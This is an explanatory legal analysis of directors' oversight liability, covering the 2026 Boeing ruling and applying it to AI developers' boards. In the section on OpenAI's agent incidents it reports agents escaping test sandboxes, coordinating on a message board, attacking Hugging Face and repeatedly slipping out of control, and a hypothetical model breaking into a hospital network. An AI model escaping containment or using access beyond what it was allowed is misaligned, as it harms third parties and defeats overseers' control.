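Three public pension funds, two from Ohio and one from Oklahoma, sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. They argued that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags and approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. They could hardly allege that the board had no way of hearing about safety, because the settlement of the earlier suit had created one. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the broader idea behind the case, that directors should face stiffer liability when a company misbehaves, reforms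 and then fails again.

Zurn dismissed the whole suit on August 13, 2026. She had joined the Delaware Supreme Court by then and returned to her old court to decide it.

### Four conditions for a red flag

The law firm Debevoise condenses her test into a sentence in Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). A report is a red flag only if it meets four conditions:

- It reached the directors.
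- It signalled illegality or serious harm to the company so clearly that they evidently had to act.
- They consciously ignored it.
- It was closely connected to the harm that followed.

The plaintiffs filled 95 pages of their complaint with extracts from three years of board and committee reports, and treated nearly every update on manufacturing risk as a red flag. Zurn found that they had shown at most "yellow flags", and objected that their approach threatened to turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Her concern makes sense, because boards would have good reason to ask for fewer frank reports if shareholders could use each one against the directors who asked for it.

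Many of the reports concerned what the judge called business risk. Directors knew that Boeing had a new and inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, that supplier defects were causing repairs, and that delays sometimes forced employees to work out of sequence. These conditions made mistakes more likely, but they were not illegal. The distinction is harder to draw in a factory, where an ordinary staffing problem like inexperience can lead a worker to leave out a bolt.

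Boeing had also warned directors about debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf. But the plaintiffs did not show that any of these problems had contributed to the blowout or to Boeing's breach of the 2021 agreement.

The plaintiffs came closer with two problems in Boeing's record-keeping. One was "stamping", in which an employee certifies that a manufacturing step is complete. In 2022 managers told the board that incorrect stamping was a compliance risk and described new training and analysis of its causes. In 2023 they reported that the rate of incorrect stamping had stayed level since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a continuing risk that managers were addressing and did not think the board had to step in. A less deferential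 judge might have asked how many years without improvement the directors could accept before their inaction counted as deliberate. Yim and colleagues read the opinion as a return to a narrower view of liability than in *Brewer*, although they note that nobody had shown that Boeing's directors deliberately delayed compliance.

The other problem was missing records of removed parts, the lapse that occurred at Renton. The board's annual compliance reports mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the FAA. But the complaint did not show that directors knew what these concerned, so Zurn held that no red flag on the subject had reached them. The uncomfortable implication is that directors who had asked what the FAA was investigating, and learned about the missing removal records, would have been in a weaker legal position than directors who never asked.

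The challenge to the production targets failed more easily. The plaintiffs did not allege that the targets broke any law, and Boeing's documents showed that it adjusted them. In April 2022, Boeing forecast that it would reach a rate of 38 planes a month by the end of that year. By December, it had marked staffing, quality and suppliers as risks and moved the date to mid-2023.

The plaintiffs also pointed to a parallel federal suit, where claims about Boeing's public statements on its safety oversight had survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024. Zurn answered that misleading investors about oversight and failing in bad faith to provide it are separate wrongs. Proof of a false safety claim therefore does not by itself establish an oversight claim, even when the false statement is about oversight.

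### The two Boeing cases compared

Boeing's board changed a great deal between the two decisions:

| | 2021 decision | 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Door-plug blowout, eight minor injuries |
| Main fault | Flight-control software that relied on one sensor | Bolts left out during a repair |
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | A committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, which met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
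| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | A subject at every meeting |
| Employees' safety complaints | Did not reach the board | Regular updates to the board on a confidential reporting program |
| First response by directors | An optional call 25 days after the first crash | A committee meeting within a day |
| Effect of the board's records | Gaps supported the shareholders | Detail supported the directors |
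| Result | Claims against directors proceeded; $237.5 million settlement | Dismissed |

The legal results are consistent, because the duty covers directors' effort and the board was plainly making more effort. But the table is a poor guide to whether the planes had become safer. The casualties differ enormously, partly because the two seats beside the opening happened to be empty. The causes differ too, so a committee might have caught the software fault and still missed the bolts. Boeing had agreed to the reforms more than two years before the blowout, yet the NTSB's final report, published in June 2025, described the mistakes at Renton as symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues".

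### McDonald's and the duties of officers

Directors usually learn of a danger later than the executives who manage it. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The case concerned David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, who had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and committed harassment himself. Under the ruling, officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the area they run, and must act on red flags there or report them to their superiors. As with directors, they breach this duty only if they act in bad faith.

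Extending the duty of oversight to officers has achieved less in practice than it seemed to promise. Laster dismissed the McDonald's suit within weeks because the directors had tried to deal with the problem. Thirteen Boeing officers escaped the 2026 suit for the same reason that officers had escaped the 2021 suit. Because the claims against the directors had failed, the board was free to decide whether to sue its own executives, and Zurn did not need to ask what any of the officers had known. An officer who concealed a danger may be safe from shareholder suits as long as the concealment worked and the board stayed innocent.

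### Outcomes since Marchand

Counts of these cases are small and go out of date quickly. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2022) lists nine Delaware opinions on oversight claims in roughly the three years after *Marchand*. Judges refused to dismiss in four of them. That rate is high for a theory with a reputation for being hopeless, but nine opinions can't support much, and they include only disputes in which someone thought a suit worth filing. Since 2023, according to Debevoise, the court has dismissed claims against several companies' directors but allowed complaints with specific facts about ignored warnings to proceed. TransUnion's directors were among those who won dismissal.

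Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began. He concludes that the doctrine has changed what boards do but rarely makes directors liable, and calls the supposed revolution "more rhetoric than reality".

Oversight claims that survive a motion to dismiss can still lead to large settlements. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) lists two. Claims that directors of Cencora, the drug distributor formerly called AmerisourceBergen, had ignored suspicious opioid shipments settled for $111 million. Meta's case, over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data, settled for $190 million. Judges have also let newer claims proceed, including *Brewer* and a September 2025 case about the drug maker Teligent, which the law firm Jenner & Block discusses in *Delaware Court Denies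 Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026).

When a case settles, no judge decides the central question of whether the directors acted in bad faith. The Meta case was the first of these cases to reach trial, in July 2025, with shareholders seeking $8 billion, but the parties settled on the second day. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* reports that no shareholder had yet won on the theory that directors had failed to oversee a company at all.

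The first oversight trial to run to its end was Blue Bell's, which finished in late March 2026, more than a decade after the listeria outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) offers a practical reason it got that far: Blue Bell's leaders lacked the insurance that has often paid to settle such claims. With the judge's decision pending, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) reported testimony that raised doubts about the company's monitoring system, but still described a win for the directors as highly probable.

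### The dispute over paperwork

Critics argue that the duty of oversight rewards paperwork, because a board can protect itself by setting up a committee, receiving reports and keeping good minutes, whether or not the product gets any safer. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Law before the Blue Bell trial that the court could use the case to explain how companies should comply while setting the standard at a level so extreme that it has "no real bite". Delaware also has a commercial reason to be lenient, because other states are trying to attract its companies by arguing that its courts are too hard on directors. In *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), the law firm Skadden describes the Boeing ruling as especially significant because of this competition.

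The advice law firms drew from the ruling partly supports this criticism. Wachtell Lipton (2026), which welcomed the decision, calls an "appropriately documented" good-faith effort a bulwark against liability. Debevoise recommends recording the diagnosis of each risk, the person responsible for it and the response. These habits are sensible, but a board that only wanted to win the next lawsuit would adopt them too, and a judge reading the minutes early in a case can't easily tell such a board from one that is trying to oversee risk.

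Defenders reply that the duty is meant to make directors ask about risks that could ruin the company and keep a record of the answers, not to guarantee results. They argue that a stricter rule would have judges reviewing operational decisions in hindsight and might drive careful people off boards, a concern Chancellor William Allen raised in his 1996 Caremark opinion.

Defenders of the duty can point to a success in the two Boeing cases. After the settlement, directors heard about defective fuselages, poor stamping and an inexperienced workforce, and they acted on some of it. In October 2023 the board authorised $100 million for Spirit, the supplier whose faulty rivets would figure in the accident. Pressure from prosecutors and regulators might have led Boeing to reform even without a lawsuit that survived dismissal, but the settlement made the safety committee and its reports mandatory.

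The critics think the pair shows that such reforms can go far without fixing the underlying problem. Managers told directors that the stamping problem had not improved, the board was satisfied with their explanation, and the law required nothing more. The new structure clearly protected the directors in court, but its effect on passengers is much harder to judge because nobody can count the accidents the committee may have prevented.

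The pension funds lost, but their complaint and Zurn's opinion made public what Boeing's managers had been telling the board about quality since 2022. Anyone can now check some of the company's safety claims from that time against those reports. Neither side emphasizes this use of the record.

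## Bringing an oversight claim against an AI developer's board

As of December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued an AI developer's directors over a missing or failed safety test. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post online by August 2026, argues that some boards are already exposed to such a claim, but notes that "no case has yet been brought". The post is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training procedures that produce its successors, with little human review of each change.

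The nearest case since then is a derivative suit against Alphabet's directors in a California federal court. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the suit accuses them of ignoring signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The alleged harm is a wave of costly copyright and biometric lawsuits. The suit may test how judges treat AI red flags, but it isn't about whether a model was safe to release.

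### A hypothetical release without a required test

Larkfield is a hypothetical listed Delaware corporation, large enough for California's frontier AI law to cover it. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises to test whether each new model can carry out a cyberattack without human help before releasing it. In March, the testers ask for three more weeks. A rival is about to launch, so the chief executive releases the model without the test, and Larkfield tells the public in the system card that it followed its framework.

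In June, the model breaks into a hospital chain's network while doing a job for another customer. The hospitals lose $600 million. Larkfield loses $200 million in cancelled contracts, legal costs and a $1 million state penalty, and a newspaper reports that the company never ran the test.

In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project similarly alleged that OpenAI broke California's law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). Larkfield's case is simpler because nobody disputes what the framework required. Its statement about following the framework was false when published, and anyone with the test logs could confirm that. It is harder to determine whether a shareholder can hold the directors responsible.

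### Inspecting the company's documents

The shareholder would begin with a books-and-records demand under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. The section sets no minimum shareholding. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose for the demand if the shareholder has a credible basis for suspecting it, and the framework, the system card and the newspaper report would probably provide one.

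The shareholder would receive much less than Boeing's shareholders did. In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which limits an ordinary inspection to a fixed list of formal records. The most useful items on the list for an oversight claim are:

- minutes of board and committee meetings,
- materials that directors received in connection with actions they took,
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

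Emails and test logs are not on the list. A judge can order a company to produce other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. If a company has no minutes, the judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

The change weakens a no-system claim less than a red-flag claim. If Larkfield's minutes never mention testing, the shareholder can still cite that omission, as Marchand did at Blue Bell. But if the chief executive emailed three directors that the test had been skipped, the shareholder would probably never see the message. In the 2021 Boeing ruling, Zurn inferred what the directors knew partly from one director's email, which a shareholder might not obtain today.

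Because of the reference to "actions", a company could also argue that the list doesn't cover a warning the directors read and did nothing about. That reading would exclude the best evidence for a red-flag claim. The company can also insist that any complaint incorporate everything it handed over, so that the judge can consider documents that help the company and that the shareholder would have left out.

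California's AI law may give shareholders back some of the information they lost when Delaware narrowed their inspection rights. The law requires quarterly reports to directors about employees' safety concerns, and board minutes will probably mention those reports. Regulators' lawsuits and employees who speak publicly can also provide facts that shareholders can no longer get through an inspection.

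A shareholder who brings a derivative suit must also have owned shares when the wrong took place. People who first bought Anthropic shares at its listing in November 2026 therefore can't sue its directors over earlier releases, although employees and investors who already held shares could.

### Showing that the board cannot decide fairly

Suppose Larkfield has nine directors. The shareholder has to show that at least five of them could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. The chief executive ordered the release, so he counts as one of the five. Two other directors are his co-founders and longtime friends, and a judge might accept that they lack independence from him. The shareholder still has to show that two of the six outside directors could not decide fairly.

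A plaintiff usually disqualifies outside directors from deciding whether the company should sue by showing that they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. When outsiders hold a majority of the board, who should control the lawsuit therefore depends mostly on whether the directors did anything seriously wrong.

Asking the board to sue doesn't avoid the problem, because Delaware judges treat the request as a concession that the directors can consider it impartially. The shareholder can then challenge only how the board refused. The company's claim against its chief executive would be the easiest to prove, but the outside directors keep control of that claim if they knew nothing.

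### Whether model safety is mission critical

To plead a no-system claim, the shareholder would argue that the safety of Larkfield's models is a mission-critical risk, so the board needed its own way of hearing about it. The argument is fairly strong for a company that sells little besides access to AI models, because it could lose its customers and its permission to operate if a model proved dangerous, much as contaminated ice cream nearly ruined Blue Bell. Developers' own documents also help, since a board whose charter commits the company to responsible AI development can hardly say it considered safety a side issue.

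A Stanford Law School post extends the argument to companies with many products. If one self-improving system writes and maintains the code under all of them, a failure could spread to every product at once, so a diversified company might be more exposed than a specialist. The post also identifies design choices that could count against a board, such as switching off permanent logs to save money or letting a model deploy its own code changes without human approval. Directors who accept such choices may be removing the records that any report to them would depend on.

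The opposing argument begins with *Marchand* and *Boeing*, which both concerned physical products that killed people, in industries with long-established safety regulators. Stanford Law School concedes that no court has yet treated the safety and controllability of self-improving AI as mission critical, and that Delaware judges have not automatically extended that label to software.

"Model safety" is also a broad category that includes help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, bad medical advice and offensive jokes. A judge could find one of these central to the business without requiring the board to monitor every test in a framework. Directors at Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising, could also argue that even a serious model failure would not threaten the company's survival.

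The case for treating severe model risks as mission critical at Anthropic and OpenAI looks stronger than the case against. But a plaintiff who proved this could still lose. The SolarWinds claim failed even though security was clearly central to the company's business.

### What the frameworks reveal about boards

A shareholder without board papers might look to the company's safety framework for evidence about its oversight. The review of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues suggests that this would rarely help. Its risk governance score covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% for no mention, through 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary wording. One researcher first scored the governance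 criteria, two more reviewed the scores, and the team combined them using weights based on its own view of what matters.

| Developer | Risk governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 75% |

Governance had the widest gap between the median score and the combined best practice. The seven zeros for internal audit contributed to this gap, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Companies in other industries have had audit committees and risk officers for decades, so the gap is hard to blame on immature science.

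The scores measure documents, and a company can have a working safety committee that it never mentions in its framework. They also measure whether a commitment exists, not its quality. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that promises outside audits and then picks auditors without enough expertise or independence. Some of the documents have since changed, including Anthropic's, which the researchers assessed in its May 2025 version. A low score could help a shareholder decide what to ask for, but it isn't evidence that a board had no reporting system.

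### When skipping a test breaks the law

If Larkfield had skipped its test in 2025, its directors would have had a good defense against a red-flag claim. Frameworks were generally voluntary then, and whether to spend three more weeks on a test looks like the kind of business risk that the SolarWinds ruling left to boards.

The same decision now violates California's law, so the rule that directors may not break the law for profit applies. A board that deliberately chose to violate the law and pay a $1 million penalty would be acting in bad faith, even though the penalty would be trivial compared with the revenue from an early launch. Delaware's duty of loyalty could therefore give the California law more force than its fines do.

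The result still depends on what the directors knew. The outcomes in the table are predictions, made by applying the earlier rulings to different versions of the Larkfield board papers.

| What the board papers show | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Managers told the board that every test was complete | Dismissal, because directors may rely in good faith on officers' reports |
| Nobody reported on testing, and no committee was responsible for it | A plausible no-system claim, if the judge considers model safety mission critical |
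| A safety committee met regularly but never heard about this test | Probably dismissal, as in the 2026 Boeing case |
| Directors learned of the missing test after release and told managers to run it soon | Uncertain; the claim is stronger if they knew that the delay was unlawful |
| Directors knew that the framework and the law required the test, and approved the release anyway | The strongest claim for the shareholder |

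A Stanford Law School post similarly concludes that a breach of the California law would be one fact among several and would not automatically prove bad faith. The post advises company lawyers to present AI safety to directors as a matter of legal compliance, and accepts that a board that ignores this advice is in more legal danger than one that never receives it. A lawyer who cared only about protecting directors could wrongly conclude that it is better not to give the advice.

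Developers can also use their choice of text to narrow the tests that the law requires, as two OpenAI documents illustrate. The company's older Preparedness Framework commits it to working with third parties on tests of models and safeguards, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law, provides only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The coalition adds that the newer document mostly covers models released to the public, while the older one also covers models used inside the company. If only the newer document counts as the framework under California law, which no court has decided, OpenAI could depart from the older one without breaking that law.

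### Settlement, trial and the money

If the complaint survived a motion to dismiss, Larkfield's directors would probably settle. Liability insurance usually stops covering deliberate wrongdoing once a court has made a final finding of it, so directors who go to trial risk having to pay personally. The shareholder also has reasons to settle, because proving what nine people knew is difficult and a trial may be years away.

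Suppose the parties settle for $60 million. The insurers pay the money to Larkfield, the shareholder's lawyers take their fee from it, and the hospitals receive nothing. A shareholder with 0.01% of the company benefits only through the value of their shares, by at most about $6,000.

The hospitals receive nothing because the duty of oversight protects the company. Damages start from Larkfield's loss of $200 million, not the hospitals' $600 million. If the hospitals sued Larkfield and won, the company would have to pay the judgment, and the shareholder could then try to recover that cost from the directors. Harm to outsiders counts in this kind of case only when the company loses money as a result, through damages, fines or lost business.

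The same rule leaves out near misses. If Larkfield had skipped the test and the model had harmed nobody, the company's loss might have been the $1 million penalty, or nothing if the state never found out. A lawyer working for a share of the recovery would have little reason to take the case, however reckless the release had been.

For people worried about the next release, the terms of a settlement could matter more than the money. Larkfield might agree to show a board committee the results of every required test before releasing a model. But the shareholder and the directors negotiate those terms, and the hospitals have no say in them.

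Outsiders who want a court to change a developer's conduct need a different kind of case. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies directly under California law. They seek an injunction, so they don't have to show that any developer lost money.

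### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Unlike Larkfield, Anthropic does not have an ordinary board. Anthropic's stock market filing of October 26, 2026 describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Through a company of their own, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share gives any right to profits.

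The founders may have more power in practice than the trust's majority suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

The trust could act on a safety failure much faster than a court. Trustees who thought the board was neglecting safety could replace the directors they had elected without proving bad faith or a financial loss. It is unknown whether they would do so, and outsiders cannot make them.

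Under this structure, public investors can't vote the directors out, so a lawsuit is one of the few ways they can put pressure on the board besides selling their shares. But people with no financial stake choose the trust's directors, so a shareholder would find it hard to argue that those directors are too close to the founders to judge a claim fairly. The more independent the board is, the more likely a judge is to let it decide whether the company should sue.

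Anthropic also discloses that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, but they still need an independent audit committee.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board structure rests partly on promises to state officials. To complete its restructuring in October 2025, it needed the Attorneys General of California and Delaware not to object. Its commitments to California appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

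- The nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. It can halt a release even if the model's risk is within OpenAI's own thresholds.
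- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the same information.
- The company publishes a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.

Delaware set similar conditions. It required at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board after the first year, and asked for advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

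The committee has more formal power over safety than anything Boeing set up, and there is some evidence that it uses that power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

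The two boards also have mostly the same members. On September 9, 2026, the foundation named the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the second director to sit only on its board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy page, counts two such directors out of eleven and says OpenAI has met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

The charter's mission-only rule could help a shareholder. Larkfield's directors might say that they had weighed a safety test against a competitor's launch. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do that, so a board paper showing that they did would be evidence that they knowingly departed from the charter. How much this helps depends on what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision, and it has not published its interpretation.

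The divided structure could also keep evidence from shareholders. A shareholder in the company can demand the company's board papers, but the safety committee belongs to the foundation, which has no shareholders. The committee's minutes would probably be available only if the company's board had received copies. State officials are better placed because the memorandum provides for regular meetings with California's Attorney General and sends disputes to a San Francisco court. There, the state would be enforcing an agreement, so it would probably not have to prove bad faith or a loss to OpenAI.

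### OpenAI's agent incidents and the four red-flag conditions

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several unreleased models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet, but the agents got out. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

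OpenAI had warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The agents broke into Hugging Face within days. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

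On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed four more. It rated two of those "critical" but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

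The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint names the foundation and the company as defendants, but no directors.

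A shareholder who wanted to sue the directors would have to meet the four conditions that Zurn applied to Boeing.

| Condition | What the public record shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reached the directors | A team saw signs in late May; leaders of the July response did not understand them | Whether any director or the safety committee heard anything before July 21 |
| It clearly signalled illegality or serious harm | Agents were reaching the internet without permission and had disabled an internal service | Whether anyone described this to the board as a legal or company-wide danger |
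| The directors consciously ignored it | OpenAI restarted the tests in July; after the attack it paused some training and added monitoring | Whether the directors knew of the restart or discussed it |
| It was closely connected to the harm | The May and July warnings involved the same kinds of behaviour as the attack | Little is missing here |

In a red-flag claim over the Hugging Face attack, the link between warning and harm is much closer than in the 2026 Boeing case. The claim is weakest on what information reached the directors. OpenAI's account suggests that the information did not even reach the leaders of its incident response. If it never reached the directors either, the claim would fail, and the company's poor internal communication would have protected its board.

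After OpenAI announced its role on July 21, its directors, like Boeing's after the Lion Air crash, no longer needed an internal system to learn of the danger. But a claim about their later conduct would need a later harm that they knowingly allowed, and many of the incidents that came to light in September and October had happened before the announcement. OpenAI had also responded visibly by pausing part of its training, requiring monitoring of more tests and telling staff to stop an activity if they could not rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. Not For Private Gain reports that the safety committee would oversee the investigation. A judge following the Boeing ruling would probably treat all this as good faith, even if it proved inadequate.

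A no-system claim would also be difficult, because the committee existed and had delayed models before. The shareholder would have to show that the committee was a formality, perhaps by proving that it had no regular way to hear about failures during internal testing. The committee's minutes from May to July would probably settle that question, but they are not public.

### Enforcing a public benefit corporation's duty to balance

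A shareholder of Anthropic or OpenAI might also argue that directors who released an untested model breached their balancing duty by giving safety too little weight. Delaware allows such suits only from shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million.

Anthropic's listing made its board far easier to sue, because any sizeable pension fund could hold $2 million of the company's stock. OpenAI is private, so the 2% rule applies in full. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake alone at close to $200 billion, so 2% of the whole company must be worth at least about $4 billion. Only a few large investors could bring such a case, and they have the most to lose from a slower release.

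A shareholder who owns enough shares to sue must still show that the directors breached the balancing duty. Directors satisfy that duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. Almost any board that discussed safety before a release could meet that standard. An ordinary oversight claim rests on a different duty, so it shouldn't require the 2% stake, but a defendant might argue that a complaint about neglected safety is really a balancing claim.

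### Texas and Nevada

If Larkfield were a Texas corporation, like SpaceX, the shareholder would face further barriers. Texas rewrote its rules in May 2025 to attract companies from Delaware. Nevada has long offered directors strong protection, but none of the main developers is now a Nevada corporation, although xAI was one before it merged with SpaceX.

| | Delaware | Texas (listed companies) | Nevada |
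|---|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect records | Any shareholder with a proper purpose | Holders of 5%, or of any amount for six months | Holders of 15% for financial records, unless the company is up to date with its SEC reports |
| Minimum stake for a derivative suit | None, except to enforce the balancing duty | Up to 3%, if the company adopts a minimum | None |
| Fault needed for damages | Bad faith, where the charter protects directors from claims of carelessness | Fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law | Fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law |

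The ownership rule may matter most, because in a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would require shareholders who together hold $30 billion of stock to join the suit. Tesla, another company that Musk runs, adopted the 3% figure within days of the law's passage. Texas also excludes emails and text messages from inspection unless the messages themselves carry out a corporate action.

A board that never asked about safety would be harder to hold liable in Texas or Nevada than in Delaware, because the shareholder would have to argue that its inattention was intentional misconduct. But both states allow claims against directors over a knowing violation of law. If Larkfield's directors knew that California law required the missing test and approved the release anyway, moving the company to either state would not by itself excuse them.

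## How Sarbanes-Oxley certification works

Directors who never hear about a problem usually escape liability under the duty of oversight. Executives relied on a similar defence in the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Jeffrey Skilling, who had run the energy company Enron until a few months before it collapsed, told Congress in February 2002 that he had not been aware of any financing arrangements designed to hide debts or inflate profits. (A jury convicted him of fraud in 2006.) Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have a system for learning what the report should disclose and have checked whether it works. Executives who say they didn't know about a problem may therefore have to explain why their system didn't bring it to their attention.

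| Provision | Who is responsible | What they state | Fault needed for a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302, every annual and quarterly report | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The report is accurate as far as they know, and they have evaluated the controls behind it | Civil penalties; an honest belief in the report's accuracy is generally a defence |
| Section 404(a), yearly | Management | Whether the controls over the accounts were effective at year-end | No penalty of its own; the ordinary law on false filings applies |
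| Section 404(b), yearly | Outside auditor | An independent opinion on the same controls | Carelessness can be enough for professional sanctions; the heaviest require recklessness, intent or repeated carelessness |
| Section 906, every report containing accounts | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The report complies with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances | Criminal penalties; the officer must have known that the report fell short |

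### What the two executives sign

The SEC prescribes the exact wording of the section 302 certification. Each officer certifies that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no false or misleading statement of an important fact and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. The officers also state that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated its disclosure controls. Finally, they state that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by people with a significant role in the controls over the accounts.

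The words "based on my knowledge" protect an executive whose subordinates lied. They don't cover the statements about what the officers themselves did, so a chief executive who signs when nobody has evaluated the controls makes a false statement about something they were in a position to know. Many companies therefore have divisional managers sign similar statements to the chief executive and chief financial officer, which also gives those managers a reason to raise problems before the report goes out.

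Section 302 contains no penalty, so the SEC enforces it through civil cases. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency can sue an officer who signs a false certification as well as one who fails to sign. It is less clear whether an officer is liable for signing a false certification through carelessness. Under Section 304, if misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and chief financial officer repay bonuses, and profits from selling company shares, for the 12 months after the false accounts came out. The *Jensen* court held that this applies even if the officers were not at fault and the misconduct was someone else's.

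Section 906 adds a shorter statement, backed by criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the section's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if the officer acted wilfully, but the act does not explain how that differs from acting knowingly.

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. Their best-known case was against Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth and was the first chief executive charged under the section. All five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to charges arising from its accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. The low number of cases is not surprising, because prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew, and once they can do that, they can usually charge securities or wire fraud, which carry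 similar or longer sentences. The threat of prosecution may still make executives read more carefully before they sign, but prosecution records can't show how often.

### The yearly assessment and audit of controls

Section 404 concerns internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable. Management must assess these controls every year and publish its conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also attest to these controls by giving an opinion on them.

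The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator created by the same act, sets the rules for this audit. Its standard *AS 2201* requires the auditor to be independent of the company and gather its own evidence. If management restricts what the auditor can examine, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. This gives auditors considerable power to obtain access, because a listed company that needs the opinion has an incomplete annual report without it.

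Management and the auditor both judge the controls as of the last day of the financial year. If a control failed in March and the company repaired it in June, the auditor can still find the controls effective in December, as long as the repaired control has run long enough to test. Quarterly reports must disclose material changes to the controls, but someone who reads only the annual opinion might never learn about the failure.

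### One quarter's revenue

Larkfield, the hypothetical AI developer whose untested model broke into a hospital network, illustrates how the audit works. Its fourth-quarter revenue is $2 billion. On December 1, a customer pays Larkfield $240 million for twelve months of access to its models. Under US accounting rules, a seller records such revenue as it provides the service, so only $20 million belongs in the quarter that ends on December 31.

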